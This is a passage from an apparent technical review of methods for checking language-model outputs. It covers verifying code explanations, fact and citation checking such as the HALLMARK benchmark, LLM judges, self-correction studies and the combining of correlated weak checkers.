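The order of work makes no difference if the model misunderstands the requirement. Ma and colleagues found the same with formal proofs. When Claude Opus 4.8 checked its code against a specification it had written, it resolved 84% to 86% of the issues, about the same as without a specification. When it was given a correct specification, it resolved 94% to 96%. Its own specifications most often failed because they left out part of what the issue required.

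### Checking an explanation of code

*Static analysis* examines source code without running it. The tool checks for a given type of fault, such as the use of a variable that has no value yet, by tracing how values can move through the program. A pass means that the tool found no fault of that type in the behaviour it modelled. A program that computes the wrong discount will still pass if it has no such fault. When the tool cannot rule out a fault, it often reports one, which leads to false alarms.

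*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to a model's explanation of a program. If a developer asks why a program has used a variable without a value, finding the answer with formal tools can take a lot of preparation, whereas a model can often answer directly from the source code. Sistla and colleagues therefore let the model answer in prose and then test its reasoning.

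A second model call turns the prose into facts in a fixed vocabulary, such as "*x* has no value at line 375" and "the value of *x* flows to *y* at line 2538". A logic program then tests whether the conclusion follows from these facts. For this question, the facts must include a variable without a value, a place that uses a value, and a flow from one to the other. The program does not check whether the facts are true of the code, which Sistla and colleagues left to future work.

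They ran a Gemini model five times on each of 20 such bugs, and a human expert judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The checker confirmed 18 of the 88 after one translation into facts, and 36 when the researchers combined five translations. The other 52, or 59%, remained unconfirmed, mostly because the translation left out facts in the explanation. A single missing fact is enough to leave a whole explanation unconfirmed. The 36 confirmed explanations covered 13 of the 20 bugs, and the checker confirmed no invalid ones.

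In a second experiment, the model judged whether two versions of a program behave the same. It was wrong about 8 of 20 pairs. The checker caught 6 of these 8 errors (a detection rate of 75%) and rejected 3 of the 12 correct answers (a false-reject rate of 25%). In one pair, the model had assumed from their names that the functions `has_value` and `IsEmpty` were exact opposites. The checker caught this error because it treats functions with different names as different. The same strictness made it wrongly reject a pair in which a programmer had only rewritten a list of cases as a series of if-statements.

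The researchers had chosen 15 of the 20 pairs because the vocabulary could describe them fully. The checker made no mistakes on those 15, and all five of its mistakes were on the other five pairs. How well it works on ordinary code therefore depends heavily on how much of that code the vocabulary can describe.

### Returning the result to the model

A model can also use the results of a check to correct its answer. In CRITIC, an early design that Zhibin Gou and colleagues published in 2023, the model drafts an answer and tests parts of it with a tool such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. It then writes a critique based on the results, revises the draft, and can repeat the cycle. The tool adds evidence that the model would not get from rereading its own work, but the model still has to choose what to test and interpret the result.

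A model can get a correct result from a tool and still give a wrong answer. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models to predict the output of 427 short programs, with 12 inputs for each. The models were right 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the type of input. Their most common mistakes were computation errors. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 instead of 8.

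For a sample of 439 computation errors, the researchers wrote the correct calculation by hand, ran it in Python, and gave the model the result together with the part of its reasoning that was still correct. This resolved 58% of the errors and left 181. Sometimes the model failed to use the result. In other cases it also misread a loop or a condition, or made a new mistake while revising. A system that had to find the faulty calculation by itself would probably do worse, because here people had already found it.

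### Having a model write the checks

Writing good checks for every kind of task takes skilled work. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had a model write the checks from examples. Their system starts with a set of tasks, a model's outputs, and a label marking each output as correct or incorrect. A model then proposes several small sets of Python functions. Each function tests one property, such as whether the final answer matches the last step of the working, and returns true or false. By default, an output passes if every function in the set returns true.

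The system then improves the sets over 20 rounds. In each round it picks the set with the highest value of

F1 + α√(log(1 + *T*)/(1 + *t*)) − β*m* + γ*g*.

F1 measures how well the verdicts match the labels. It is high only if most outputs given a verdict have the matching label and most outputs with that label get the verdict. The second term favours sets that the search has rarely picked, where *T* is the total number of picks so far and *t* is the number of times the search has picked this set. The third term penalises larger sets, where *m* is the number of functions in the set. The last term rewards sets that correctly judge more than half of the correct outputs and more than half of the wrong ones; *g* is 1 for these sets and 0 for all others. The researchers tuned the weights α, β and γ for each task.

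One model call then examines examples of the chosen set's false accepts and false rejects, and a second call writes up to three revised versions. At the end, the system keeps the set with the best F1, or the smaller one if two score about the same. The final sets had one to six functions. They are not fully deterministic, because a model first extracts the values that the functions read.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested the sets on GPT-4.1's answers to four benchmarks. The largest gain was on ComplexFuncBench, whose tasks need several calls to outside functions. The F1 of GPT-5.4's checks there rose from 30.1 to 85.1. The F1 of Claude Haiku 4.5's checks on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, stayed at 37.8.

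Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, three of the five models started with an F1 of exactly 38.8. If the F1 is an average over correct and wrong outputs, a checker that flagged every answer would get the same score, so these models' checks were probably useless at the start. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow detailed instructions, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 25.7 to 39.5. A checker would score 25.7 by passing every output and 39.5 by flagging every output, so the gain of 13.8 points may not reflect any ability to tell right from wrong.

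The search also appears to have used the same labelled answers that produced these scores, which would inflate the scores. A harder test used answers to the same questions from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks for ComplexFuncBench still scored 74.3, down from 96.4, but GPT-5.4's fell from 85.1 to 49.7, no better than its first attempt. A company that changes its model would therefore have to test its learned checks again.

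Finally, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the best set of checks for each benchmark as a tool and told it to run at least one on its draft. Accuracy rose by 17 points on IFBench (from 34.7% to 51.7%), 6.6 on AIME, 3.9 on LiveCodeBench, and only 1.6 on ComplexFuncBench, although the checks there were the most accurate. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka think the feedback on IFBench was more direct and easier to act on, whereas the tasks in ComplexFuncBench are more complex and involve more tools for the model to keep track of.

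## Checking facts and citations against sources

Most factual errors in prose can be found only by comparing the text with a source, such as a document, a database or the web. A biography can give the wrong year of birth and still be internally consistent. A long answer may contain dozens of statements, most of them true, so a single verdict on the whole text is of little use. The usual approach is to check each statement separately.

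### The standard procedure

A model first splits the text into *claims*, short statements that each contain one fact, and replaces words such as "she" or "there" with names so that each claim makes sense by itself. It then drops statements that nobody could check, such as opinions and advice. For each remaining claim, a search engine or database returns passages, and a model decides whether they support the claim.

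Sewon Min and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with FActScore, which measures the share of a text's claims that a trusted source supports. Its method of splitting text into claims works only for biographies, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, covers other subjects and uses Google Search. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), SAFE drops claims unrelated to the user's question, then runs up to five searches for each remaining claim. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators 72% of the time, and according to *MAD-Fact* (2025), SAFE was right in 76 of 100 randomly chosen disagreements.

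In 2024, Liyan Tang, Philippe Laban and Greg Durrett introduced MiniCheck, a small model that uses less computation to estimate whether a given document supports a given sentence. It doesn't require splitting the sentence into separate claims or searching for evidence, but someone has to supply the right document.

### Where errors enter

Suppose a model writes this paragraph about an invented library:

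"The Marlow Street Library opened in 1911. Its first librarian said she thought it was the largest in the county. It lent 40,000 books in its first year and closed for repairs in 1954."

Everything here is true except the last date, which should be 1956.

| Claim after splitting | What the search returns | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library opened in 1911 | A town history that gives 1911 | supported | correct |
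| The library was the largest in the county | A survey that lists a larger one | unsupported | false reject |
| The library lent 40,000 books in its first year | Nothing, because the annual report is not online | unsupported | false reject |
| The library closed for repairs in 1954 | A 1954 news item about plans to repair it | supported | false accept |

Splitting the paragraph removed the context from the claim about the county. The paragraph gave the claim as the librarian's opinion, but the checker tested it as a fact. *CREDENCE* (2026) documents the same fault in FActScore-style splitting, which turned a sentence about what people "said they thought" into a bare statement of belief and dropped the number from "1,000 years" in another. On three of five datasets, this splitting gave worse fact-checking scores than leaving the claims whole. A method that kept quantities and attributions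 scored better than both on all five.

A checking system can also drop claims before checking them. VeriScore, a 2024 successor to SAFE, argues that SAFE's relevance filter removes many checkable claims. Any errors in those claims go unchecked, so a high score on the remaining claims may hide low coverage.

The source for the lending figure is missing, so the result depends on what the checker does when it finds nothing. Some checkers can answer "not enough information", while others must choose between "supported" and "unsupported". In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for inspecting a model's reasoning that flags a step as a factual error whenever sources are absent or in conflict. They accepted extra false alarms, which users have to sort out, in order to catch more errors.

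The news item about the repairs is related to the claim but does not support it. Wang, Du and colleagues found in *ElementCheck* (2026) that collecting more text of this sort can make detection worse. GPT-4o-mini detected 16% of unsupported sentences with ten search snippets per sentence, 11% with twenty snippets, and 9% with passages from full web pages. When the system took the parts of a sentence it could not confirm, rewrote them as narrower claims and searched again for those, detection rose to 52%, but false rejects also rose, from about 5% to 11%.

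### Fewer searches and fewer model calls

Checking each claim separately is slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, found that VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract 23 claims from an average answer of 14 sentences, then 23 searches and 23 more model calls to judge them. This takes about 100 seconds. Their replacement searches once per sentence and gives all the results to a small trained model, which extracts and judges every claim in one pass. It is 6.6 times as fast. It gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different one on 18%, and missed 15%.

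*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training a model to decide when to search. EAVer groups claims about the same person or event, searches only for groups it is unsure of, and keeps notes on the results for later claims. The table compares it with earlier methods on human-labelled texts. FIRE is a 2025 method that keeps searching only while its confidence is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

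| Method | Searches per text | False-accept rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1% | 69.3 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% | 64.6 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 42.1% | 72.2 |

The methods that searched more were not better at checking claims. SAFE searched most and accepted the largest share of unsupported claims, while Claude Opus 4.8, working from memory alone, beat every method except EAVer. Memory is less useful for recent events or obscure subjects, however. Even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims, and these scores cover only claims that a method extracted in recognisable form.

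Another way to save work is to break up only sentences with a complicated structure and judge simple ones whole, as Wang and colleagues' ElementCheck does. With GPT-4o-mini, it used 26 model calls and 21 searches per text, compared with 125 calls and 94 searches for SAFE. The two scored about the same on coverage multiplied by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of correct sentences passed. FastFact, which relies more on the model's memory, used 23 calls and about 5 web lookups but reached a verdict on only 44% of sentences.

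A small model can also do the first round of checking. The system in Vinod (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, uses MiniCheck to score each claim against a supplied document and searches the web only if the score falls between 0.25 and 0.80. On 300 biomedical claims, the full system reached a balanced accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 61.4% for MiniCheck alone, and only a minority of the facts needed a web search. However, MiniCheck measures support, so a low score can mean either that the document contradicts a claim or that it does not mention it. Vinod's system treats both as refuted. The checker in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) avoids this problem by never letting its small model reject a claim. The small model accepts claims when its confidence is above 0.99 and passes the rest to a larger model.

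### HALLMARK: 2,526 references

A reference in a bibliography seems easier to check than a sentence, because it has fixed fields and large databases list most published papers. Even so, GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, found invented references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

Kim and colleagues built HALLMARK to compare the citation checkers that authors and conferences might use. It contains 1,036 correct references, mostly to machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023, and 1,490 false ones of 14 types. The researchers made most of the false entries by altering real ones or having a model invent them, and collected 108 from documented incidents. A single lookup can expose some types, such as a DOI (the permanent code that publishers assign to a paper) that leads nowhere. Others require comparing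 several fields, for example when a real title appears with another paper's authors. The hardest to detect include titles off by a word, such as "Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Attention Is All You Need", and plausible entries that are wholly invented.

The results below are for the development set, which has 513 correct and 606 false references. The last column is calculated with the precision formula from the first section, assuming 2% of references are false.

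| Checker | Detection rate | False-reject rate | Precision of a flag at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database tools | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| Rule-based tool | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| Rules first, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

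The DOI lookup misses most false references because it tests only one field. It accepts a real DOI attached to the wrong title, and it can't check entries without a DOI, which include more than half of the correct references.

The models without tools judged each reference from memory. GPT-5.1 caught every placeholder author and every nonexistent conference, but only 45% of the entries with swapped authors and 58% of those with slightly altered titles. Most models also tended to flag papers they had never seen. On correct references from 2024 and 2025, many of them newer than its training data, GPT-5.1's false-reject rate rose to 76%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.7, which has more recent training data, stayed at 7%.

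The rates also depend on the prompt. In a test on 150 entries, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false rejects from 58% to 21%. The ranking of the models barely changed, so the table is a better guide to which model to choose than to how many false rejects to expect.

### Why database tools raised false alarms

Access to databases should help with unfamiliar papers, and it raised GPT-5.1's detection rate by 13 percentage points. But it also raised the false-reject rate by almost 7 points and the estimated cost per thousand references from $1.55 to $5.61. Sonnet 4.6's false-reject rate rose more, from 12.7% to 43.1%, when it could call the rule-based tool. The 12.7% figure comes from an earlier run than the one in the table.

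Kim and colleagues trace the false alarms to how the models interpreted failed searches. A model could consult several databases, and it tended to flag a reference as soon as one of them returned no match. None of these databases is complete, so a real paper is often missing from at least one, and consulting more of them under this rule makes a false alarm more likely.

To separate the effect of the rule from that of the model, the researchers searched three databases for every title and applied different rules to the same results. A rule that flagged a reference if any database lacked it caught 83.5% of false references but also flagged 72.9% of correct ones. Requiring all three databases to lack it reduced the share of correct references flagged to 4.9%, but caught only 25.1% of false ones, because a real title with the wrong authors or conference still turns up in a title search. The rule-based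 tool also looks for contradictions between the reference and the record it finds, which lets it catch 82.0% of false references while flagging 5.1% of correct ones.

If a checker treats a technical failure as "no record found", it can wrongly flag a real reference as fabricated. One such failure occurred during the experiments, when the database Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key. It is safer to report that the search failed and leave the reference undecided.

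Tools wrongly flag far fewer correct references where databases have good records. Kim and colleagues also used 341 references that ChatGPT had written on a wide range of subjects and that two other researchers had checked by hand. The correct ones were all journal articles that databases list. GPT-5.1 with the rule-based tool wrongly flagged 4.5% of these correct references, compared with 47.0% on the development set.

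### Rules first, a model for the rest

The design with the best results runs the rule-based tool, bibtex-updater, on every reference and sends only the uncertain ones to a model. The tool starts with checks that need little or no searching, such as whether the year is in the future and whether the DOI exists. It then searches several databases and ranks the records it finds by a score weighted 70% on the title and 30% on the authors. Finally, it compares the best match with the reference field by field.

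On the development set, this first stage flagged 384 references, passed 498 and forwarded 237 to Sonnet 4.6. With up to five tool calls per reference, Sonnet flagged 151 of these, passed 2 and left 84 unresolved. The researchers counted those 84 as flags, which gives the 99.0% detection rate and 3.7% false reject rate in the table.

The model contributed very little to the result. Flagging all 237 without calling a model would have changed only two verdicts, and the false-reject rate would have been at most 4.1%. The rules had already cleared nearly all the correct references, so almost everything left was false.

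The model contributed much more on biomedical references, where the tool's assumptions about names, dates and journal titles often fail. The rules could not classify 71% of 152 correct references, so flagging every uncertain entry would have been useless. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system classified all 152, wrongly flagging 18.9% of them, and caught 97.5% of the false references in the same test. A second stage is therefore worth adding when the uncertain cases include many correct references as well as many false ones.

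Checking references need not be expensive. The rule-based tool costs a fraction of a cent per reference, and Sonnet 4.6 with that tool costs about $13 per thousand. Sending a fifth of the references to the model would cost about $3 per thousand overall, if the forwarded references cost the same to check. Asking Sonnet 4.6 about every reference without tools also costs about $3 per thousand.

The figures for the rules-first design are an upper bound, because Kim and colleagues developed the tool alongside the benchmark, and the tool's checks partly mirror the benchmark's error types. On a held-out set of 831 references, detection was again 99.0%, but false rejects rose to 5.8%. The references from ChatGPT are a more independent test of the tool alone. The tool caught 92.9% of the false ones and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the correct ones, but it found only 3 of the 12 with the wrong authors.

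### When false references are rare

If 200 of 10,000 references (2%) are false, Sonnet 4.6 without tools catches 183 of them and wrongly flags 1,578 correct ones, so about 10% of its flags are right. The rules-first design catches 198 and wrongly flags 363, so about 35% of its flags are right. At the false-reject rate from the held-out set, that figure drops to 26%.

The two checkers differ by only 15 caught errors, but Sonnet 4.6 raises more than four times as many false alarms as the rules-first design. For a conference with 10,000 submissions of 50 references each, Sonnet 4.6 would raise about 79,000 false alarms and the rules-first design about 18,000. If a person needs five minutes to look up each flagged reference, those false alarms would take about 6,600 hours and 1,500 hours to check, which far outweighs the cost of running either checker.

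The true share of invented references may also be far below 2%. If each of the 53 NeurIPS papers contained two invented references and accepted papers cite about 50 works each, the share across all accepted papers was roughly 0.04%. At that rate, only about 1% of the flags from the rules-first design would be right. GPTZero may have missed some invented references, and rejected submissions may contain more, but Kim and colleagues found a rate indistinguishable from zero when they measured real submissions. Checking every reference makes more sense for authors, who know which papers they have read and can correct their bibliographies before submitting.

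### What counts as a false reference

In four of HALLMARK's 14 error types, the paper is real but the reference gives the wrong conference, presents a preprint as published, leaves out authors, or gives a preprint the wrong venue and year. These types make up 139 of the 519 false references in the held-out set. A reader could still find the paper in every case, so it is debatable whether such a reference is false or only careless.

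Kim and colleagues rescored 20 checkers, counting a flag on any of these entries as a false accusation. Sixteen checkers changed rank, and the rule-based tool used on its own overtook the rules-first design. The rules-first design lost more because it had flagged 99% of these entries, compared with 60% for the tool. Under this scoring, the rules-first design's false-reject rate on the held-out set rises from 5.8% to about 35%. A real bibliography would contain a different share of such mistakes, so the size of the change would also differ.

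Conferences define invented references differently. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML told its senior reviewers to count a reference as invented only if no document with a similar title exists. Under that rule, a reference can name the wrong conference or even have a swapped list of authors without counting as invented, though the second scoring still treated a swapped list as an error. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, also counted references with egregiously wrong details. ACL, a conference on language technology, made invented references grounds for rejection without defining them. A conference therefore needs to settle on a definition before using these scores to choose a checker.

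## Language models as checkers of other models and of themselves

People often use another language model to check things that no program or database can settle, such as whether an argument holds together or whether a legal memo answers the client's question. A language model can attempt these checks because it can read any text and follow instructions in plain language. It can give a verdict on close to 100% of outputs, but it accepts some wrong ones and rejects some correct ones, and it may miss the errors that the first model tends to make.

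### Four kinds of model checker

| Checker | What it reads | What it returns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with a rubric | The task, the output and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion | One or more calls to a general model |
| Scorer of final answers | The task and the finished answer | One number | Training, then a single quick reading |
| Scorer of single steps (process reward model) | The task and the steps so far | A number for each step | Labels for individual steps, then repeated scoring |
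| Checker that reasons first | The task and the answer | Written reasoning, then a verdict | Writing the reasoning |

A scorer has to learn from examples, whereas an LLM judge needs no special training because the developer puts the criteria in the prompt. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a scorer made from a small language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number. The scorer was trained on correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematics problems. If a correct solution scores *r*₁ and an incorrect one *r*₂, training mainly reduces −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. This quantity shrinks as *r*₁ increases relative to *r*₂. Since it depends only on the difference between the scores, they can rank solutions to one problem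 but need not be calibrated.

A process reward model can also show where a solution goes wrong, but checking every step leaves less compute for writing solutions. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives a simple formula for this tradeoff. If writing a solution takes *G* units of compute and checking it takes *c*₀ + *c*₁*g*, where *g* runs from 0 (only the end) to 1 (every step), a budget of *C* units allows *C*/(*G* + *c*₀ + *c*₁*g*) solutions. With *G* = 1, *c*₀ = 0.1 and *c*₁ = 0.4, a budget of 30 allows 27 solutions checked at the end, or 20 checked at every step. Training data are another obstacle because someone has to label individual steps, as Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When To Solve, When To Verify*.

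A checker that reasons first works through the solution in writing and then answers a question such as "Is this answer correct?" Its score is the probability it gives to the word "Yes", and developers often average several such scores. Writing out the reasoning takes a lot of computation, because a model can read a whole text in one pass but has to write one word or part of a word at a time. Montgomery and colleagues compared Heimdall, a checker that reasons first, with their own scorer, which does not, on 32 solutions to a competition problem. The scorer used 2% of the computation that had gone into writing the solutions, while Heimdall used over 50% more than the writing had.

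### One call or many

A judge with fifty criteria can check them all in one call or make a separate call for each. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, and the legal AI company Harvey tested both options on 40 tasks with 2,348 criteria from their own benchmark of legal work. They used Claude Opus 4.7, judging one criterion at a time, as the reference. Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents* that a single call cost about a tenth as much as separate calls, because the judge read the documents only once.

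Every model agreed with Opus's reference verdicts less often when it judged all the criteria together. DeepSeek V4 Flash then passed 15.6% of the criteria that Opus had failed, up from 10.7%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that share fell from 48.4% to 34.7%, but it was far too lenient in both cases. No lawyer supplied the reference verdicts, so these figures measure agreement with Opus and not correctness. Even GPT-5.5 disagreed with Opus on 4.3% of the criteria.

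*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of using GPT-4 to check 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning, most of which contained a mistake. GPT-4 had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. It was right 39.8% of the time with one call for the whole text and 52.9% with a call for each step. When it also wrote out its reasoning about each step, accuracy fell to 43.4%.

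Across the models tested, accuracy on the texts without a mistake fell considerably as the checking became more detailed. Tyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each extra call is another chance to report a fault. If a checker has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, it will flag about 40% of correct ten-step solutions. A judge that checks each criterion separately has the same problem when an output must pass every criterion.

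### Asking a model to check itself

The simplest arrangement is to ask the model that wrote an answer to review it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that this often made answers worse. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. The two rounds took four extra model calls. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

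Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. GPT-4's score on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5% under this method, since the model could not change an answer that was already correct. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the literature up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that self-correction worked on general tasks through prompting alone. It did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, or after training on many examples.

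The main difficulty seems to be finding the mistake. When Tyen and colleagues told a model where its first mistake was and had it backtrack to that point, results improved on all five kinds of task, with little harm to answers that were already correct. Two years later, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still struggled to locate the first wrong step, even when given a correct solution.

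More recent models do better, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their answers without tools or outside information. The table shows some of the results as percentages of all questions. In SAT problems, the model must find values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

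| Task and model | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| SAT, Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| BBEH multiple choice, Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

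Self-review works well on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems because the answer can be checked directly, though a short program would check it more reliably and with very little computation. On Humanity's Last Exam, where no such test exists, self-review raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score by about one point, but the model lost more than a quarter of its originally correct answers.

The two Gemini models are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Stav and colleagues suggest that such models gain less from a separate review if they already correct themselves while reasoning. They compared the revised answers only with the first ones, so some of the gains may come simply from using more computation. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) argues that a review should also have to beat a longer first attempt, and that researchers should report how often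 the review changes a correct answer.

### Does it matter whose mistake it is?

A model that can correct an error in a user's message may fail to correct the same error in its own reply. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by planting identical errors in both places. If a model corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply, its "blind spot" is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%. Tsui attributes this to training examples that rarely show anyone correcting a mistake partway through an answer. The data used to train reasoning models contain many such corrections.

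Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. But the experiment added it after wrong answers, so the result does not show how many correct answers the same prompt would turn into wrong ones. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results for unaided models. A range of models, including ones with no special training in long reasoning, often recovered from errors planted in their reasoning.

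*Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends having the model review its work in a fresh session, where the text looks like somebody else's. This is easy to do, but it doesn't change the model's knowledge, and Tsui's results suggest a limited benefit. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had really made when those errors were presented as another person's.

### When checkers miss the same errors

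Using a second model as the checker helps only to the extent that its mistakes are different. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors, and the system flags an output if either one does. Out of 100 wrong outputs, the first checker misses 20. If the second is as likely to miss these as any others, it misses 4 of them, so the pair misses 4%. But the 20 may be hard for any model. The second checker could miss 12 of them and only 8 of the other 80, which is still 20% overall, and the pair would then miss 12%. In general, if each misses a share *m* and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss an error with probability

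*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.2, this gives 4% for ρ = 0, 12% for ρ = 0.5 and 20% for ρ = 1, where the second checker catches no errors that the first one misses.

A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker independently flags 10% of correct outputs, together they flag 19%. In the invoice example from the first section, with an error rate of 5%, an independent second checker would catch errors worth another $0.40 per output but add $0.43 in false alarms and $0.10 in running costs. It would pay for itself only if catching an error were worth more than about $66, rather than the $50 assumed in the example. If the two checkers' misses overlap as in the 12% case, that threshold doubles to about $132.

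Real models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The study also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each marker overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers they shared with it were marked correct. It underestimated the accuracy of better models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

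*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap in the models' errors. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among them was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

LLM judges also tend to accept the same wrong answers. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed the verdicts of eight LLM judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted about half of them. At that rate, if the judges erred independently, six or more would have accepted the same wrong answer in about 15% of cases, but they did so in a third.

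Asking more judges is therefore not always worthwhile. On the mathematics problems, a majority of nine calls accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, up from 50.7% for a single call, and 95.5% of correct ones, up from 93.1%. The accuracy of the selected answers barely changed. On science questions from GPQA, nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one call, and final accuracy rose by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of answers to choose from. When a question has plenty of answers to choose from, a majority vote makes the accepted ones more reliable only if it multiplies the acceptance rate for correct answers by more than it multiplies the rate for wrong ones.

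### Weaver: weighting many weak checkers

A simple vote gives a poor checker as much influence as a good one. Weighting the votes can correct this, but measuring each checker's accuracy normally takes many labelled examples. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a method that estimates these accuracies mostly from how often the checkers agree with one another.

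Suppose checker *i* accepts a share *a*ᵢ of correct answers and a share *b*ᵢ of wrong ones, and a share *P* of all answers are correct. If the checkers err independently, checkers *i* and *j* both accept an answer with probability

*P*·*a*ᵢ·*a*ⱼ + (1 − *P*)·*b*ᵢ·*b*ⱼ.

Weaver can count how often both checkers in a pair accept an answer, and it estimates *P* from labels for about 1% of the questions. Each pair gives one equation, and each checker gives another based on how often it accepts answers overall. With 33 checkers, there are 561 equations for 66 unknown rates. Weaver looks for the rates that fit the equations best, then uses them to weight each checker's verdicts. If a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, its approval triples the odds that an answer is correct. If the rates are 60% and 50%, approval raises the odds by only a fifth.

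Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks and used 33 open models to check them. Average accuracy was 68.4% for the first answer, 72.2% for a majority vote among the answers, and 87.7% for the answer chosen by their method, Weaver. A perfect checker would have reached 91.9%. Choosing answers by an unweighted average of ten highly ranked scorers gave an accuracy of only 69.1%.

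Running dozens of large checkers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a much smaller model to imitate Weaver's scores. The smaller model kept over 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking by 99.97%. The researchers trained and tested it on different parts of the same benchmarks, so it may do less well on other kinds of question.

The method's weakness is that it assumes checkers err independently. If two judges share the same mistakes, they will agree often, and the equations can then overestimate the accuracy of both. Iyengar's results suggest that Weaver's scores are not reliable on every type of question. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for LLM judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, while a single call to a judge gave 46% to 49%. Saad-Falcon and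 colleagues had reported 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, but they used a newer model to write the answers and a smaller selection of the questions.

### More attempts or more checking

Computation spent on checking could instead pay for more attempts and a vote among them. Studies that compare the two at the same number of attempts make checking look better than it is, because they leave out its cost. Singhi and colleagues count both. If writing one solution costs one unit and each check costs λ units, then *S* solutions with *V* checks each cost

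*S*(1 + λ*V*).

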